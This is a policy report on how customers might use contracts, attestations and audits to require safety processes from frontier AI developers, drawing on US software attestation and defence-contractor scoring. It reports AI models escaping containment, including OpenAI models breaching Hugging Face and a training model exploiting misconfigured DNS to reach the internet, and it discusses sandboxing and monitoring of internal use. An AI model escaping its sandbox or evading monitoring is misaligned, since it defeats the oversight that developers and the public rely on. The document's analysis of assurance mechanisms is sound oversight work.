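# Can customers require safety processes from frontier AI developers? Contract terms, vendor attestations and independent checks

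## What a customer can ask for, and how a claim about process is checked

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train general-purpose AI models at or near the best current capability. Most organisations that use these models buy access rather than train or host them, and the purchase contract is one of the few places where they can make demands of the developer. Buyers of ordinary software already use contracts to ask how the supplier built the product. The supplier usually answers with an attestation, a signed statement that it meets a requirement such as following the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), the main US list of practices for building software securely. An AI customer could ask for a similar statement about safety, but its value would depend on what the contract specifies and who checks the answer.

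A hospital might license a model to summarise patient notes. Its software would send each note to the developer's servers through an API (application programming interface) and get a summary back. Doctors could compare the summaries with the notes, but they could not see what data went into the model, which tests the developer ran before release, who inside the company can copy the model, or what an unreleased successor is doing on the developer's network.

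The hospital may not have a contract with the developer. Cloud providers brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). A hospital that buys from a cloud company can bind the developer only through a flow-down clause, which requires the cloud company to impose the same term on its own suppliers.

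### Product, process and disclosure

The hospital could set requirements on the product, for example that summaries must not omit a recorded drug allergy in more than one note in ten thousand. It could set requirements on the process, meaning how the developer builds, tests, secures and releases a model. Or it could require disclosure, meaning the developer must hand over test results, give notice before replacing the model, and report incidents.

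People who write standards generally prefer to regulate the product. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises basing standards on performance where possible, so as not to impede innovation. It gives the example of a water pipe. A performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and lets the manufacturer choose the material. A design standard requires copper of a given gauge, which excludes a steel pipe that might work just as well.

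This advice works poorly for software. A buyer can learn most of what they want to know about a pipe from a pressure test, but a program can pass every ordinary test and still have a hidden flaw that an attacker later finds the input to trigger. No buyer can try all the inputs. Security engineers therefore shifted their attention to earlier stages of development. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a "shift left", in which developers design safety into a system and deal with problems early in its development. The paper recommends research towards the same shift in frontier AI.

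Another reason to look at process is that a frontier model can cause harm before it becomes a product. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) points out that merely developing a high-risk model may lead to harm if the model leaks, if someone steals it, or if it causes damage while the developer uses it internally. Testing the hospital's summaries would not measure any of these risks.

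Disclosure is easier for a developer than changing how it works, and it gives the buyer something to check the other promises against. But a developer can satisfy a disclosure requirement by accurately reporting the results of weak tests, so contracts may do better to combine disclosure with a remedy. Observer's *Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton Call for A.I. Safeguards* (2026), an opinion piece addressed to corporate buyers, proposes that large customers demand independent test results relevant to their own use, access to evidence after an incident, corrective action when agreed controls fail, and a right to suspend use in the meantime. Most of these demands concern the customer's own deployment. They would apply to work inside the developer's laboratory only if the contract's "agreed controls" covered it.

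### Who checks the claim

The international standard *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020) provides the standard vocabulary for checks and sorts them by the interest of whoever performs them. In a first-party check, the provider examines its own work. In a second-party check, the examiner has a user's interest, such as the hospital itself or an agency that buys for many hospitals. In a third-party check, the examiner is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user.

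If the developer pays an outside consultant to review its test records and controls the consultant's work, ISO/IEC still count the review as first-party. They define independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority, so an auditor can take the developer's money and remain independent. They define impartiality separately, as objectivity about the outcome. An auditor who hopes to be hired again next year might meet the definition of independence and still favour the client.

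Observer's piece uses the collapse of Barings, a British bank, to show what can happen when people check themselves. Nick Leeson ran the bank's Singapore trading operation and also controlled the back office that recorded and settled his trades. He concealed losses of about £827 million, and the bank collapsed in 1995. An internal audit had flagged the weakness of this arrangement a year earlier, but management did not deal with it promptly. A customer who asks whether a developer has internal safety reviews should therefore also ask what the reviewers can make the company do.

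Buyers often use "audit", "attestation" and "certification" interchangeably. In an audit, someone gathers information and judges how far it meets requirements set beforehand. An attestation is a statement, issued after a decision, that someone has demonstrated that the requirements are met. ISO/IEC call the provider's own attestation a declaration and an outside body's attestation a certification, although in software purchasing "attestation" alone usually means a statement signed by the vendor. An audit can end without a certificate, for instance when the hospital uses a contractual audit right to inspect records and keeps the findings to itself. ISO/IEC note that an attestation does not in itself give anyone a legal guarantee. The hospital has a remedy for a false one only if the contract or a statute provides it.

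ISO/IEC also distinguish verification from validation, which matters a good deal for AI safety. Verification confirms that a claim about past events is true, while validation confirms only that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. An auditor can use records to verify the claim "We tested this model for help with biological weapons before release." But "We will stop if a model becomes too dangerous" is a promise, and beforehand an auditor can only check whether the company has the tests, the authority and the shutdown mechanism it would need to keep it.

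Carnahan and Phelps write that purchasers and regulators generally use a supplier's own declaration where the risk from non-compliance is low, where suitable penalties exist, or where there is a way to take bad products off the market. Frontier models fit the first condition poorly. They partly meet the third, since a developer can switch off a model it serves through an API, but nobody can recall a stolen copy. The case for accepting a developer's declaration therefore depends heavily on penalties. Carnahan and Phelps add that certification may give more confidence, because its rules require the certifier to decide free of commercial and financial pressure.

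### The safety processes a buyer might name

A customer could ask for many different processes. The UK government listed nine in October 2023, including model evaluations, security controls, incident and information sharing, and monitoring for misuse. It presented them as options and said it was not mandating any combination. Six processes seem the most relevant to a customer that wants to protect more than its own service.

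**Dangerous-capability tests before release.** The developer checks whether a model could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The contract would need to specify when the tests take place and how hard the testers try, since a weak test makes a model look safer than it is. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve developers' policies by the evaluation organisation METR, found that only seven commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities.

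**Isolation of test environments.** The UK government's nine headings don't include this one, which became urgent in 2026. In July, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then rebuilt its research systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training with no live internet access, inside restricted "sandboxes" and virtual machines, with network barriers around the whole cluster. OpenAI also has its strongest models try to escape. But on 20 September, a model in training exploited a misconfigured DNS, the system that translates web addresses into network addresses, and gained limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's disclosures.

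**Protection of model weights.** Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. This is why eleven of the twelve policies METR examined include commitments on weight security.

**Monitoring of internal use.** Developers' staff use models earlier than customers do, often with wider access to code and company systems. OpenAI says it now monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

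**Incident reporting.** The UK government suggested that developers share details of safety and security incidents with governments, other developers, independent third parties and the public as appropriate. A customer could also ask to be notified, but it would have to write its own definition of an incident. A writer who advises companies on AI reports in Observer that they have no shared idea of what counts as an AI incident.

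Someone at the developer must have the **authority to stop a release**, and its systems must enforce the decision. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release, and it has held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. IT之家 reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after the September escape. OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds. Its commitment to human oversight is looser. OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions about whether protections suffice, and a customer could reasonably want "must" instead.

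Nearly all of these details about OpenAI come from OpenAI itself. They are more specific than most first-party claims, but a hospital cannot confirm them on its own. Outside checking has begun on a small scale. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that the company signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026.

### Frontier safety frameworks

Instead of drafting six clauses from scratch, a customer can refer to a frontier safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company adopted such a policy that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had done so.

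In the usual framework, the company sets a threshold by describing a capability that would make severe harm more likely, tests its models for that capability, and commits to stronger security and safeguards once a model reaches the threshold. Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR compared set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. As written, these commitments cover much of what the hospital might want.

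A frontier safety framework is not yet a standard. Carnahan and Phelps quote the international definition of a standard, which is a document established by consensus, approved by a recognised body and intended for common and repeated use. Each company writes the framework that binds it, so the contents vary. Google DeepMind's covers harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as well as weapons and cyberattacks. G42, a developer in Abu Dhabi, names biological threats and offensive cyber operations.

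Even when two frameworks address the same danger, they set different thresholds. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. It meets Anthropic's nearest equivalent, in the version METR examined, if it significantly helps people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a biological weapon. A model can reach Microsoft's "High" level by helping an expert with a novel threat. The same model might therefore meet one company's threshold but not another's, and each company judges whether its own models meet its threshold.

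The company can also change its thresholds. All twelve frameworks contain provisions for updating them, and Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting its own in August 2026 after one of its models neared the critical cyber threshold. Rapid changes in the technology are a good reason to allow amendments, but if a hospital's contract only requires the developer to "follow its framework," the developer can change its obligations by amending the framework. The hospital would be better protected by a contract that attached a dated copy and required notice of changes. California's Senate Bill 53 partly addresses the problem by requiring large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, though they still set the thresholds.

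AI still lacks a common, detailed list of controls. Ee and colleagues noted in 2023 that NIST's cybersecurity catalogue holds about 1,000 controls in 20 families and that AI had no equivalent. In 2026 developers were still writing early drafts. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It offers initial guidelines, which the company expects to change. OpenAI has a commercial reason to want other developers held to the same standards. It had paused training of its most capable models, and Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of that pause when it called for common standards.

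### What a signature tells the buyer

Suppose the hospital settles on a requirement and vendors sign an attestation that they meet it. How much should it believe them? As an illustration, with figures not taken from any survey, say that 60 of 100 vendors comply. All 60 sign the attestation, but so do 80% of the other 40, or 32 vendors. The hospital could instead rely on an independent check that passes all 60 compliers and 30% of the others, or 12 vendors.

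| What the hospital sees | Compliers | Non-compliers | Chance that the vendor complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| A signature | 60 | 32 | 60 of 92, about 65% |
| A passed check | 60 | 12 | 60 of 72, about 83% |

The signature changes the hospital's estimate by only five points because almost every vendor signs, compared with 23 points for the check, even though the check misses nearly a third of the vendors that should fail.

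The result relies on the simplifying assumptions that compliance is all or nothing, the signature and the check concern the same requirement, the hospital knows nothing else about the vendor, and every compliant vendor signs and passes the check. It also depends on the share of vendors that comply to begin with. If only 20 in 100 complied, which could be realistic for a new and costly practice, a signature would raise the chance of compliance to about 24% and a passed check to about 45%, so a vendor that passed would still more likely than not be out of compliance.

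The value of a signature depends most on the assumption that 80% of non-compliers would sign. If heavy penalties deterred most of them and only 20% still signed, a signature alone would raise the chance that the vendor complies to about 88%, which is higher than the check achieves. A signature can therefore be informative if a false one is likely to be penalized, which requires somebody to look at least occasionally. A specific requirement also helps, because a vendor that promises "appropriate" testing can sign in good faith whatever it does, and penalties will not deter a person who thinks the statement is true.

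### Why the customer may not ask

All of this assumes that the customer wants the assurance. The hospital has strong reasons to care about wrong summaries, outages and leaked records, because they cost it money, expose it to lawsuits and harm its patients. If thieves copied the developer's most capable model and used it to make a pathogen, the hospital would suffer along with everyone else, whichever vendor it had chosen. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction, such as that from greenhouse gas emissions, a negative externality. A buyer can sincerely care about such harm and still give it too little weight when comparing prices.

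Some invented numbers illustrate how large the gap could be. Suppose a safety process costs a developer $50 million a year, which it recovers by charging 1,000 customers $50,000 each, and the process prevents $1 billion a year in expected harm to the world. The hospital's share of that harm is one part in a million, or $1,000, so it will not pay $50,000 to avoid it. Bargaining together would not help the customers much, because their combined benefit is $1 million against a cost of $50 million. Joint purchasing gives buyers more power over a developer, but it does not change what they want, even though they have little power individually (ITPro notes that no single customer accounted for more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026).

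There is some evidence of how large customers use their leverage. NDTV's *Palantir, Nvidia To Curb AI Use Over Data Safety Fears*, relaying a report by The Information, says that big technology companies pressed Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026 for guarantees about their intellectual property. Palantir wanted an irrevocable promise that Anthropic would retain none of its data. Customers had also objected to a new Anthropic policy of keeping usage logs for 30 days to guard against "complex and novel attacks", so they were opposing a process that the developer presented as a safety measure. The report rests partly on unnamed sources, and companies have legitimate reasons to keep confidential data off other companies' servers. This is only one episode, but it is consistent with what the theory predicts.

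The main reply is that the two kinds of safety overlap. A model that diverts computing power to unauthorised tasks would alarm people who worry about losing control of AI, and also annoy the customer paying for it. A bank whose AI agent moves money without permission must answer to its clients and regulators, as Observer points out, so it has its own reason to demand that developers train and monitor models to stay within their instructions. The security that keeps thieves from a model's weights may also protect customer records. Even a purely self-interested business would rather avoid the economic turmoil that a serious AI accident would bring.

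This reply is persuasive for monitoring, containment and much of security. It is weaker for tests of biological-weapons capability, which do not improve patient summaries, and for the authority to halt a model that the hospital hoped to buy. It also does not apply to safety research that a developer gives away. Publishing a useful method also makes rival models safer, but the developer's own customers have little reason to pay extra for that. A national government is the buyer whose interests come closest to the public's, because it is accountable for the damage to everyone else.

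## The US government's software attestation form, 2021 to 2026

The US federal government has already tried something close to what the hospital might attempt. From September 2022 to January 2026, its policy was that agencies should use software only from producers that attested to secure development practices. The policy concerned ordinary software security and covered AI only incidentally. But the government had far more buying power than a hospital, and a published standard for vendors to agree to.

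### From SolarWinds to a required signature

In 2020, attackers who had broken into SolarWinds, a company that makes network-management software, hid malicious code in updates that the company sent to its customers, including federal agencies. The updated software still worked, so customers could not have caught the problem by testing its functions. In May 2021, President Biden issued Executive Order 14028, *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity*, which the law firm Akin Gump describes as a direct response to SolarWinds and similar incidents. One reason given in the order is that commercial software development often lacks transparency and adequate controls against tampering. Biden told NIST to write guidance on secure development and told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues instructions to federal agencies, to make agencies follow it.

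The core of NIST's guidance was the SSDF. In February 2022, Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson, in *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1*, arranged its practices in four groups:

- **Prepare the organisation:** have the people, processes and tools in place to develop software securely.
- **Protect the software:** guard code from tampering and unauthorised access.
- **Produce well-secured software:** design, write, review and test it so that few vulnerabilities remain at release.
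- **Respond to vulnerabilities:** find the flaws that remain, fix them, and stop similar ones from recurring.

NIST divides each practice into tasks and illustrates them with examples of tools and methods, none of which are compulsory. This suits companies of different sizes but makes it harder for an outsider to tell whether a particular company has complied.

OMB's *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (memorandum M-22-18, 2022) turned the guidance into a purchasing rule. Agencies had to get a signed statement from the producer before using its software, which OMB defined broadly enough to include operating systems, cloud services and products with software inside them. The producer's own statement was the minimum, and an agency could require an outside assessment instead if the product was critical enough. Agencies had 270 days to collect statements for critical software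 and a year for all other software.

The government did not meet this schedule. In June 2023, OMB's *Update to Memorandum M-22-18* (2023), or M-23-16, reset the deadlines to run from the approval of a common form. It clarified that agencies did not need statements from the makers of components inside a product, because OMB thought the producer of the finished product was best placed to ensure its security. Agencies also did not need statements for free, publicly available software such as web browsers, because its users have no chance to negotiate with the producer.

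The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the final form in March 2024. According to DEVOPSdigest's *Assessing the Response (or Lack Thereof) to the Secure Software Attestation Form*, vendors had until 11 June to submit it for critical software and until 11 September for all other software. Agencies also had to instruct their own purchasing staff. The Department of Commerce did so in *Procurement Memorandum 2024-08* (2024), signed on 31 May, eleven days before the first deadline and more than three years after Biden's order.

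### What the signatory stated

CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) contain the whole form, which is short. The signatory attests that, "to the best of my knowledge", the company presently makes consistent use of the following practices:

1. It develops and builds the software in secure environments. At a minimum, it separates and protects those environments, logs and audits access, enforces multi-factor authentication, limits the use of risky software inside them, encrypts sensitive data, and monitors for attacks and responds to them.
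2. It makes a good-faith effort to keep its source code supply chain trustworthy, using automated tools or comparable processes to manage vulnerabilities in its own code and in other companies' components.
3. It keeps records of where its code and components came from, to the greatest extent feasible.
4. It checks for vulnerabilities on an ongoing basis and before each release, has a policy for dealing with those it finds before release, and runs a programme through which outsiders can report flaws.

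Some of these items are easy to check, such as whether a company enforces multi-factor authentication. Others depend on judgement, since people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a good-faith effort or as feasible. The fourth item requires a policy for dealing with flaws before release, but that policy might allow the company to ship a product with some known flaws. A vendor could therefore sign honestly and still sell software that an attacker can break into.

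The chief executive or an employee with authority to bind the company must sign the form. Earlier drafts allowed only the chief executive or the chief operating officer to sign, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes. The seniority matters because an executive who has to sign a statement has a reason to ask the engineers whether it is true. The signature has no expiry date and covers future versions of the product until the vendor tells the agencies that its practices no longer conform. The signatory promises to give that notice.

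A vendor that could not attest to every practice could instead list the ones it did not follow, describe what it did to reduce the resulting risk, and submit a plan with milestones for closing the gaps. Under M-22-18, an agency that found these documents satisfactory could keep using the software. OMB tightened this in 2023, so that the agency also had to ask OMB for an extension or stop using the software. This was a sensible way to avoid forcing agencies to abandon useful products overnight. However, it gave vendors a reason to ignore a gap and sign the form, because admitting the gap brought a plan, a deadline and attention from the White House.

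A vendor could also submit an outside assessment in place of the signature, so a buyer would usually get one or the other. The assessment had to cover every element of the form, and the assessor had to be certified by FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services, or approved in writing by an agency official.

CISA warned signatories that wilfully giving false or misleading information could violate the criminal statute 18 U.S.C. § 1001. Because signatories attest only to the best of their knowledge, a prosecutor would have trouble convicting an executive who was careless rather than dishonest. A false statement might also make the vendor liable under the False Claims Act, which imposes triple damages and penalties on those who knowingly make false claims for federal money.

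### Signatures without routine checks

Agencies had to collect the statements, but neither memorandum told them to check any given share, so an agency that filed the forms without reviewing them would have risked little under the memoranda. OMB did ask agencies to plan training for staff who would review and validate the statements. It also let agencies ask vendors "as needed" for artifacts, which are records showing that the work took place, such as the results of an automated scan or a software bill of materials (a list of the components in a product). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes the agencies' duty as collecting and validating attestations, and a diligent agency might have done both.

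To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose skipping the practices saves a vendor $2 million, and being caught in a false statement costs it $20 million in penalties and lost contracts. A vendor that cares only about money will sign falsely if it thinks the chance of being caught is below 10%. If exposure depends on a breach or a whistleblower, that chance might be 2%, which makes the expected cost of lying $400,000, less than the $2 million saved. If the government instead examined 15% of vendors and reliably caught the liars among them, the expected cost would be at least $3 million, so inspecting a minority of vendors would be enough to make lying unprofitable.

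Biden's last cybersecurity order, Executive Order 14144, took roughly this approach. He signed it on 16 January 2025, four days before leaving office. According to the order, some providers commit to following security practices "yet do not fix well-known exploitable vulnerabilities in their software", so the government needed greater assurance that vendors did what they attested to (Federal Register, 2025).

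Under the order, vendors would send CISA machine-readable attestations, high-level artifacts to support them, and a list of their civilian agency customers. CISA would check every form for completeness and continuously validate a sample against the artifacts. If the evidence fell short, CISA would notify the vendor and the customer agency, and consider the vendor's response. The National Cyber Director, a White House official, would publish the results, naming the vendors and software versions. Biden encouraged the director to refer failed attestations to the Attorney General.

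In ISO/IEC's terms, this would have been a second-party check, because CISA would have acted for the agencies that used the software. Publication would also have let customers outside government, such as the hospital, look up a vendor's result without negotiating their own audit rights. The main weakness is that the vendor would have supplied the artifacts. A company's engineers can ignore its written policy, and someone who reads only the policy can't tell whether they follow it.

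This plan was never tried. The order gave OMB 30 days to recommend contract language, and the government's procurement rule-makers another 120 days to review it and begin amending the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing. CISA then had 30 days after the amendment to set up its programme. Even if everyone had met every deadline, the programme would not have been due until mid-July. On 6 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14306, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), which deleted the relevant subsections.

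The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) called the deleted provisions "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance checklists ahead of genuine investment in security. It also accused Biden of micromanaging technical decisions better left to agencies, which can weigh them against their own budgets. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025) says that earlier administrations had tried to consolidate responsibility for cybersecurity at the federal level, while this order moved some responsibilities to industry and removed others. However, Trump kept NIST's work on updating the SSDF. Agencies also still had to collect the forms for another seven months, though the government had no plan to check them against the standard.

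### The form becomes optional

On 23 January 2026, OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), or M-26-05, revoked both earlier memoranda. Agencies may still use CISA's form, and their contracts may require a vendor to provide a list of components on request. Agencies must keep an inventory of their software and hardware and develop assurance policies that match their own risks, and each agency head is responsible for the result.

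OMB gave three reasons: the old policy was burdensome, it diverted agencies from developing tailored requirements, and it neglected insecure hardware.

CISA estimated that each form would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, including the time to gather information but not the cost of adopting the practices. A vendor that had to start scanning its code or rebuild its development environment might have spent a great deal. But the policy was meant to get vendors to do those things, so it is odd to count the whole cost as a defect. The more serious complaint is that a vendor that already had good security gained nothing from proving it on a government form.

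The argument about tailoring is weakened by the fact that M-22-18 only set a minimum. An agency could already ask for an outside assessment, a list of components or other evidence when a product was important enough. Tim Mackey, who works on software supply chain risk at the security company Black Duck, makes this point in SC Media's *The Trump administration’s recent OMB memo walks back important Secure-by-Design concepts*. OMB could make a stronger argument about staff time, because an agency that has to collect forms for every product has less time to examine the few whose failure would be disastrous.

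OMB is right that the form did not cover hardware as such. That seems like a reason to add a hardware requirement, but it does little to explain why OMB had to drop the software requirement.

Mackey concedes that vendors can game attestations, but he defends them as the cheapest step above simply trusting the supplier and calls M-26-05 a step backward. His company has a commercial interest in demand for software security, but his argument doesn't depend on that. If a signature brings a small benefit at a small cost, the government needs some reason to think the cost is larger.

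OMB has not offered figures that would settle this. In M-23-16, it planned to start collecting metrics by June 2024 on how many products in use fell short of the minimum requirements and how many extensions and waivers agencies had. It cited no such figures when it revoked the policy, and neither did the White House in its fact sheet. The form can therefore fairly be called "unproven", but there is also no proof that it displaced genuine investment in security. Figures on how many vendors signed would not be enough, since they don't measure whether the vendors' software got safer. A useful study would compare how often attackers exploited flaws in products before and after their makers signed, and make the same comparison for similar vendors that did not sell to the government.

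Law firms that advise contractors worry mostly that requirements will now differ between agencies. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) describes the form as one of the few standardised cybersecurity requirements that applied to contractors across all federal agencies. Contractors must now track requirements by agency or even by contract. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* notes that vendors can no longer rely on a single federal framework. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach*, some agencies had already modified CISA's form, and vendors could now see many more versions. A vendor that meets the common form's requirements may not be able to sign an agency's own version.

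This could increase paperwork for some vendors. A company that sells to 20 agencies could have reused one company-wide attestation. If each agency wrote its own form of similar length, the company would spend about 67 hours filling them out instead of 3 hours and 20 minutes. But if most agencies asked for nothing, it would spend less time than before. Lawyers at Covington say in Inside Government Contracts that it is uncertain whether and how quickly agencies will develop their own processes.

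The Biden and Trump administrations both doubted the value of vendors' signed attestations, although their rhetoric suggests more disagreement. By January 2025, Biden's officials had concluded that the attestations were not enough, and they wanted evidence. Trump's officials let agencies stop collecting the attestations.

### How far the form would have reached an AI developer

A developer that sold an agency access to a hosted model would probably have had to sign the form, since OMB's definition of software included cloud-based services and the form covered products that change continually. The developer would have attested to the security of its development environments and code, without saying anything about dangerous capabilities.

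Many agencies would not have got even that from the developer. Suppose an agency bought a document-search product that a smaller vendor had built around a frontier model. The vendor would sign the form for the finished product, and the model would probably count as a third-party component, so the agency would not need a statement from the model's developer. The vendor had to take some steps to manage the risk from components, but it did not have to make its suppliers sign the form. The hospital that buys through a cloud company would have the same problem if its contract had no flow-down clause.

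NIST extended the underlying standard, the SSDF, to AI with a supplement numbered SP 800-218A. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) covers how organisations source data for models and how they design, train, fine-tune and evaluate them, but not how they deploy and operate AI systems. NIST describes the supplement as a starting point that each organisation should adapt and warns against treating it as a checklist. Three of its additions show its uses and limits for an AI customer.

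The SSDF already called for companies to store code securely. Booth and colleagues extend this to models, weights, training pipelines and reward models (models that score another model's outputs during training). This helps prevent theft, but a developer could guard its weights perfectly and still sell access to a model it had never tested for whether it could help someone build biological weapons.

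SP 800-218A adds a practice on the integrity of training data to the SSDF's group on producing well-secured software, using PW.3, a number that version 1.1 left unused. Developers may get data from unknown or untrusted sources, and an attacker who plants material in it could change how the model behaves, so developers who follow the practice check for tampering. Genuine data can also teach a model things that would help a terrorist, and data can pass an integrity check without anyone considering that risk.

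A company can record every change to its source code, but a model's final weights exist only after training, and the company may be unable to track everything that went into them. Booth and colleagues advise organisations to apply secure practices as far as they can and to document what those practices do not cover. Such a document would help a customer establish which model it was using and how much the developer knew about the model's origins, but not whether the developer should have released it.

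Booth and colleagues state that the SSDF and the supplement address only cybersecurity risk. They suggest that a customer could make an agreement with the model developer, or with the company that builds a product on the model, that specifies who is responsible for each practice and how each party will attest to it. The hospital could include such an agreement in the security part of its contract.

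The table compares the CISA form with the six safety processes a customer might want, to give a rough idea of how much would remain to be written.

| Safety process | Nearest statement in the CISA form | What an AI safety clause would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | The vendor checks for security vulnerabilities before release | Tests of what the model can help people do, and how hard testers must try |
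| Isolation of test environments | The vendor separates and protects its development environments | Barriers that stop a model from getting out, as well as attackers from getting in |
| Protection of weights | The vendor secures its environments and encrypts sensitive data | An explicit mention of weights, and the kind of attacker they must be safe from |
| Monitoring of internal use | The vendor monitors operations and responds to cyber incidents | Monitoring of what unreleased models do inside the company |
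| Incident reporting | The vendor tells agencies if it stops following the practices | Notice of safety incidents, with a definition of one |
| Authority to stop a release | The vendor has a policy for dealing with vulnerabilities before release | A threshold for stopping, and someone with the power to enforce it |

The form comes closest to covering AI safety processes for three areas: isolation, model weight security and monitoring. Companies already use similar methods in these areas against human attackers. OpenAI's September escape involved misconfigured DNS, the sort of mistake a network engineer would recognise from ordinary security work.

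### Why secure development was easier to standardise

NIST based the SSDF on existing advice about secure development, citing established documents for its tasks and giving the advice a common vocabulary. AI developers' frontier safety frameworks are the beginnings of something similar. They share an outline but have different thresholds, so there is no agreed point at which a company should stop.

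Software engineers also know many of the flaws they are looking for. If a web form lets a visitor's input run as a database command, everyone agrees that this is a mistake that should be fixed. Booth and colleagues discuss some AI risks of this kind, including poisoned data, stolen weights and user queries that hijack a system. But a dangerous capability may not be a mistake. A model that understands virology well enough to help a vaccine researcher may also help someone make a weapon. The developer cannot simply remove the harmful use and keep the rest, so it has to decide how much risk to impose on people who have no part in the contract. Engineers have no special authority to make that decision for them.

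The tools for checking software and AI models also differ. An automated scanner can point to a suspicious line of code, which a programmer can change before running the scanner again. AI developers have tests for dangerous capabilities, but a model may fail to show an ability because the tester prompted it poorly. Booth and colleagues write that AI development is "still much more of an art than an exact science", and that some models may be too complex to inspect thoroughly.

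A standard for AI safety could be written before better tools exist. Software scanners also miss flaws, and the CISA form required vendors only to use scanners or something comparable, not to prove that their products had no flaws. An AI standard could require a developer to test every model before release and before wide internal use, to spend a stated amount of effort on drawing out its abilities, and to give the results to someone outside the team that built it. An auditor could verify all of this from records. Compliance would show that the developer had looked reasonably hard for danger. It would not show that the model is safe, but a customer would learn much more from it than from a promise of "appropriate" testing.

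NIST's more recent work on the SSDF still focuses on security. Trump's June 2025 order called for a preliminary update by 1 December 2025 and a final version within 120 days after that. NIST's *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), a public draft from that December, recommends high-level practices for reducing software vulnerabilities. A buyer can draw on this work for requirements on protecting model weights, access controls and development environments, but would have to adopt the developer's own framework or negotiate terms itself to cover capability thresholds and the decision to halt a release.

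## Defence contractors' cybersecurity scores: from self-assessment to outside certification

Like the civilian agencies that collected CISA's form, the Pentagon depends on suppliers whose security it cannot see. They range from large aerospace companies to machine shops with a handful of employees, and they keep sensitive engineering drawings on their own networks. The Pentagon first asked contractors to promise that they would protect this information, then to score their own security, and then planned to have outsiders check the scores. The Justice Department has also made contractors pay for false statements about their security, which provides some evidence of what such statements can cost a vendor.

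### From a promise to a score

Contractors often hold controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but must be protected under a law, regulation or government policy. A standard clause in defence contracts, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires companies with such information to follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements. Contractors had until the end of 2017 to implement them. At first, the Pentagon mostly took a contractor's acceptance of the clause as evidence of compliance.

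The Pentagon trusted contractors' self-assessments too much. In 2019, its inspector general audited a small sample of contractors and reported that they did not consistently implement the required controls. Some failures were basic, such as weak passwords and missing multi-factor authentication.

From November 2020, contractors had to score themselves using a method the Pentagon had published, and post the result in a government database. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) explains that a contractor starts with 110 points and loses some for each requirement it has not met. It loses 5 points if the gap could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of data, 3 if the effect would be specific and confined, and 1 if it would be limited or indirect. If a, b and c are the numbers of unmet requirements with weights of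 5, 3 and 1, then:

Score = 110 − (5a + 3b + c)

A contractor that misses four requirements worth 5 points each, two worth 3 and three worth 1 scores 110 − (20 + 6 + 3) = 81, although it meets 101 of the 110 requirements. The lowest possible score is −203. There is no universal pass mark, but a contractor needs a system security plan, a document that describes its systems and how it protects them, to calculate a score.

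A score leaves less room for argument than the "good-faith effort" in CISA's form. Two competent people who assess the same network should get similar results, so a large difference between their scores needs an explanation.

### MORSECORP's 104

The Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* lists the facts that MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor for the Army and the Air Force, admitted when it settled in 2025. In January 2021, the company reported a score of 104. In July 2022, an outside consultant told it that its score was actually −142. The company did not correct the score in the database until June 2023, three months after the government had served it with a subpoena about its cybersecurity.

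A score of 104 means a company lost 6 points, so it missed at most six requirements. A score of −142 means it lost 252 points. Since no requirement is worth more than 5 points, MORSECORP must have missed at least 51 of the 110. The difference is too large to be explained by reasonable disagreement over a few borderline requirements.

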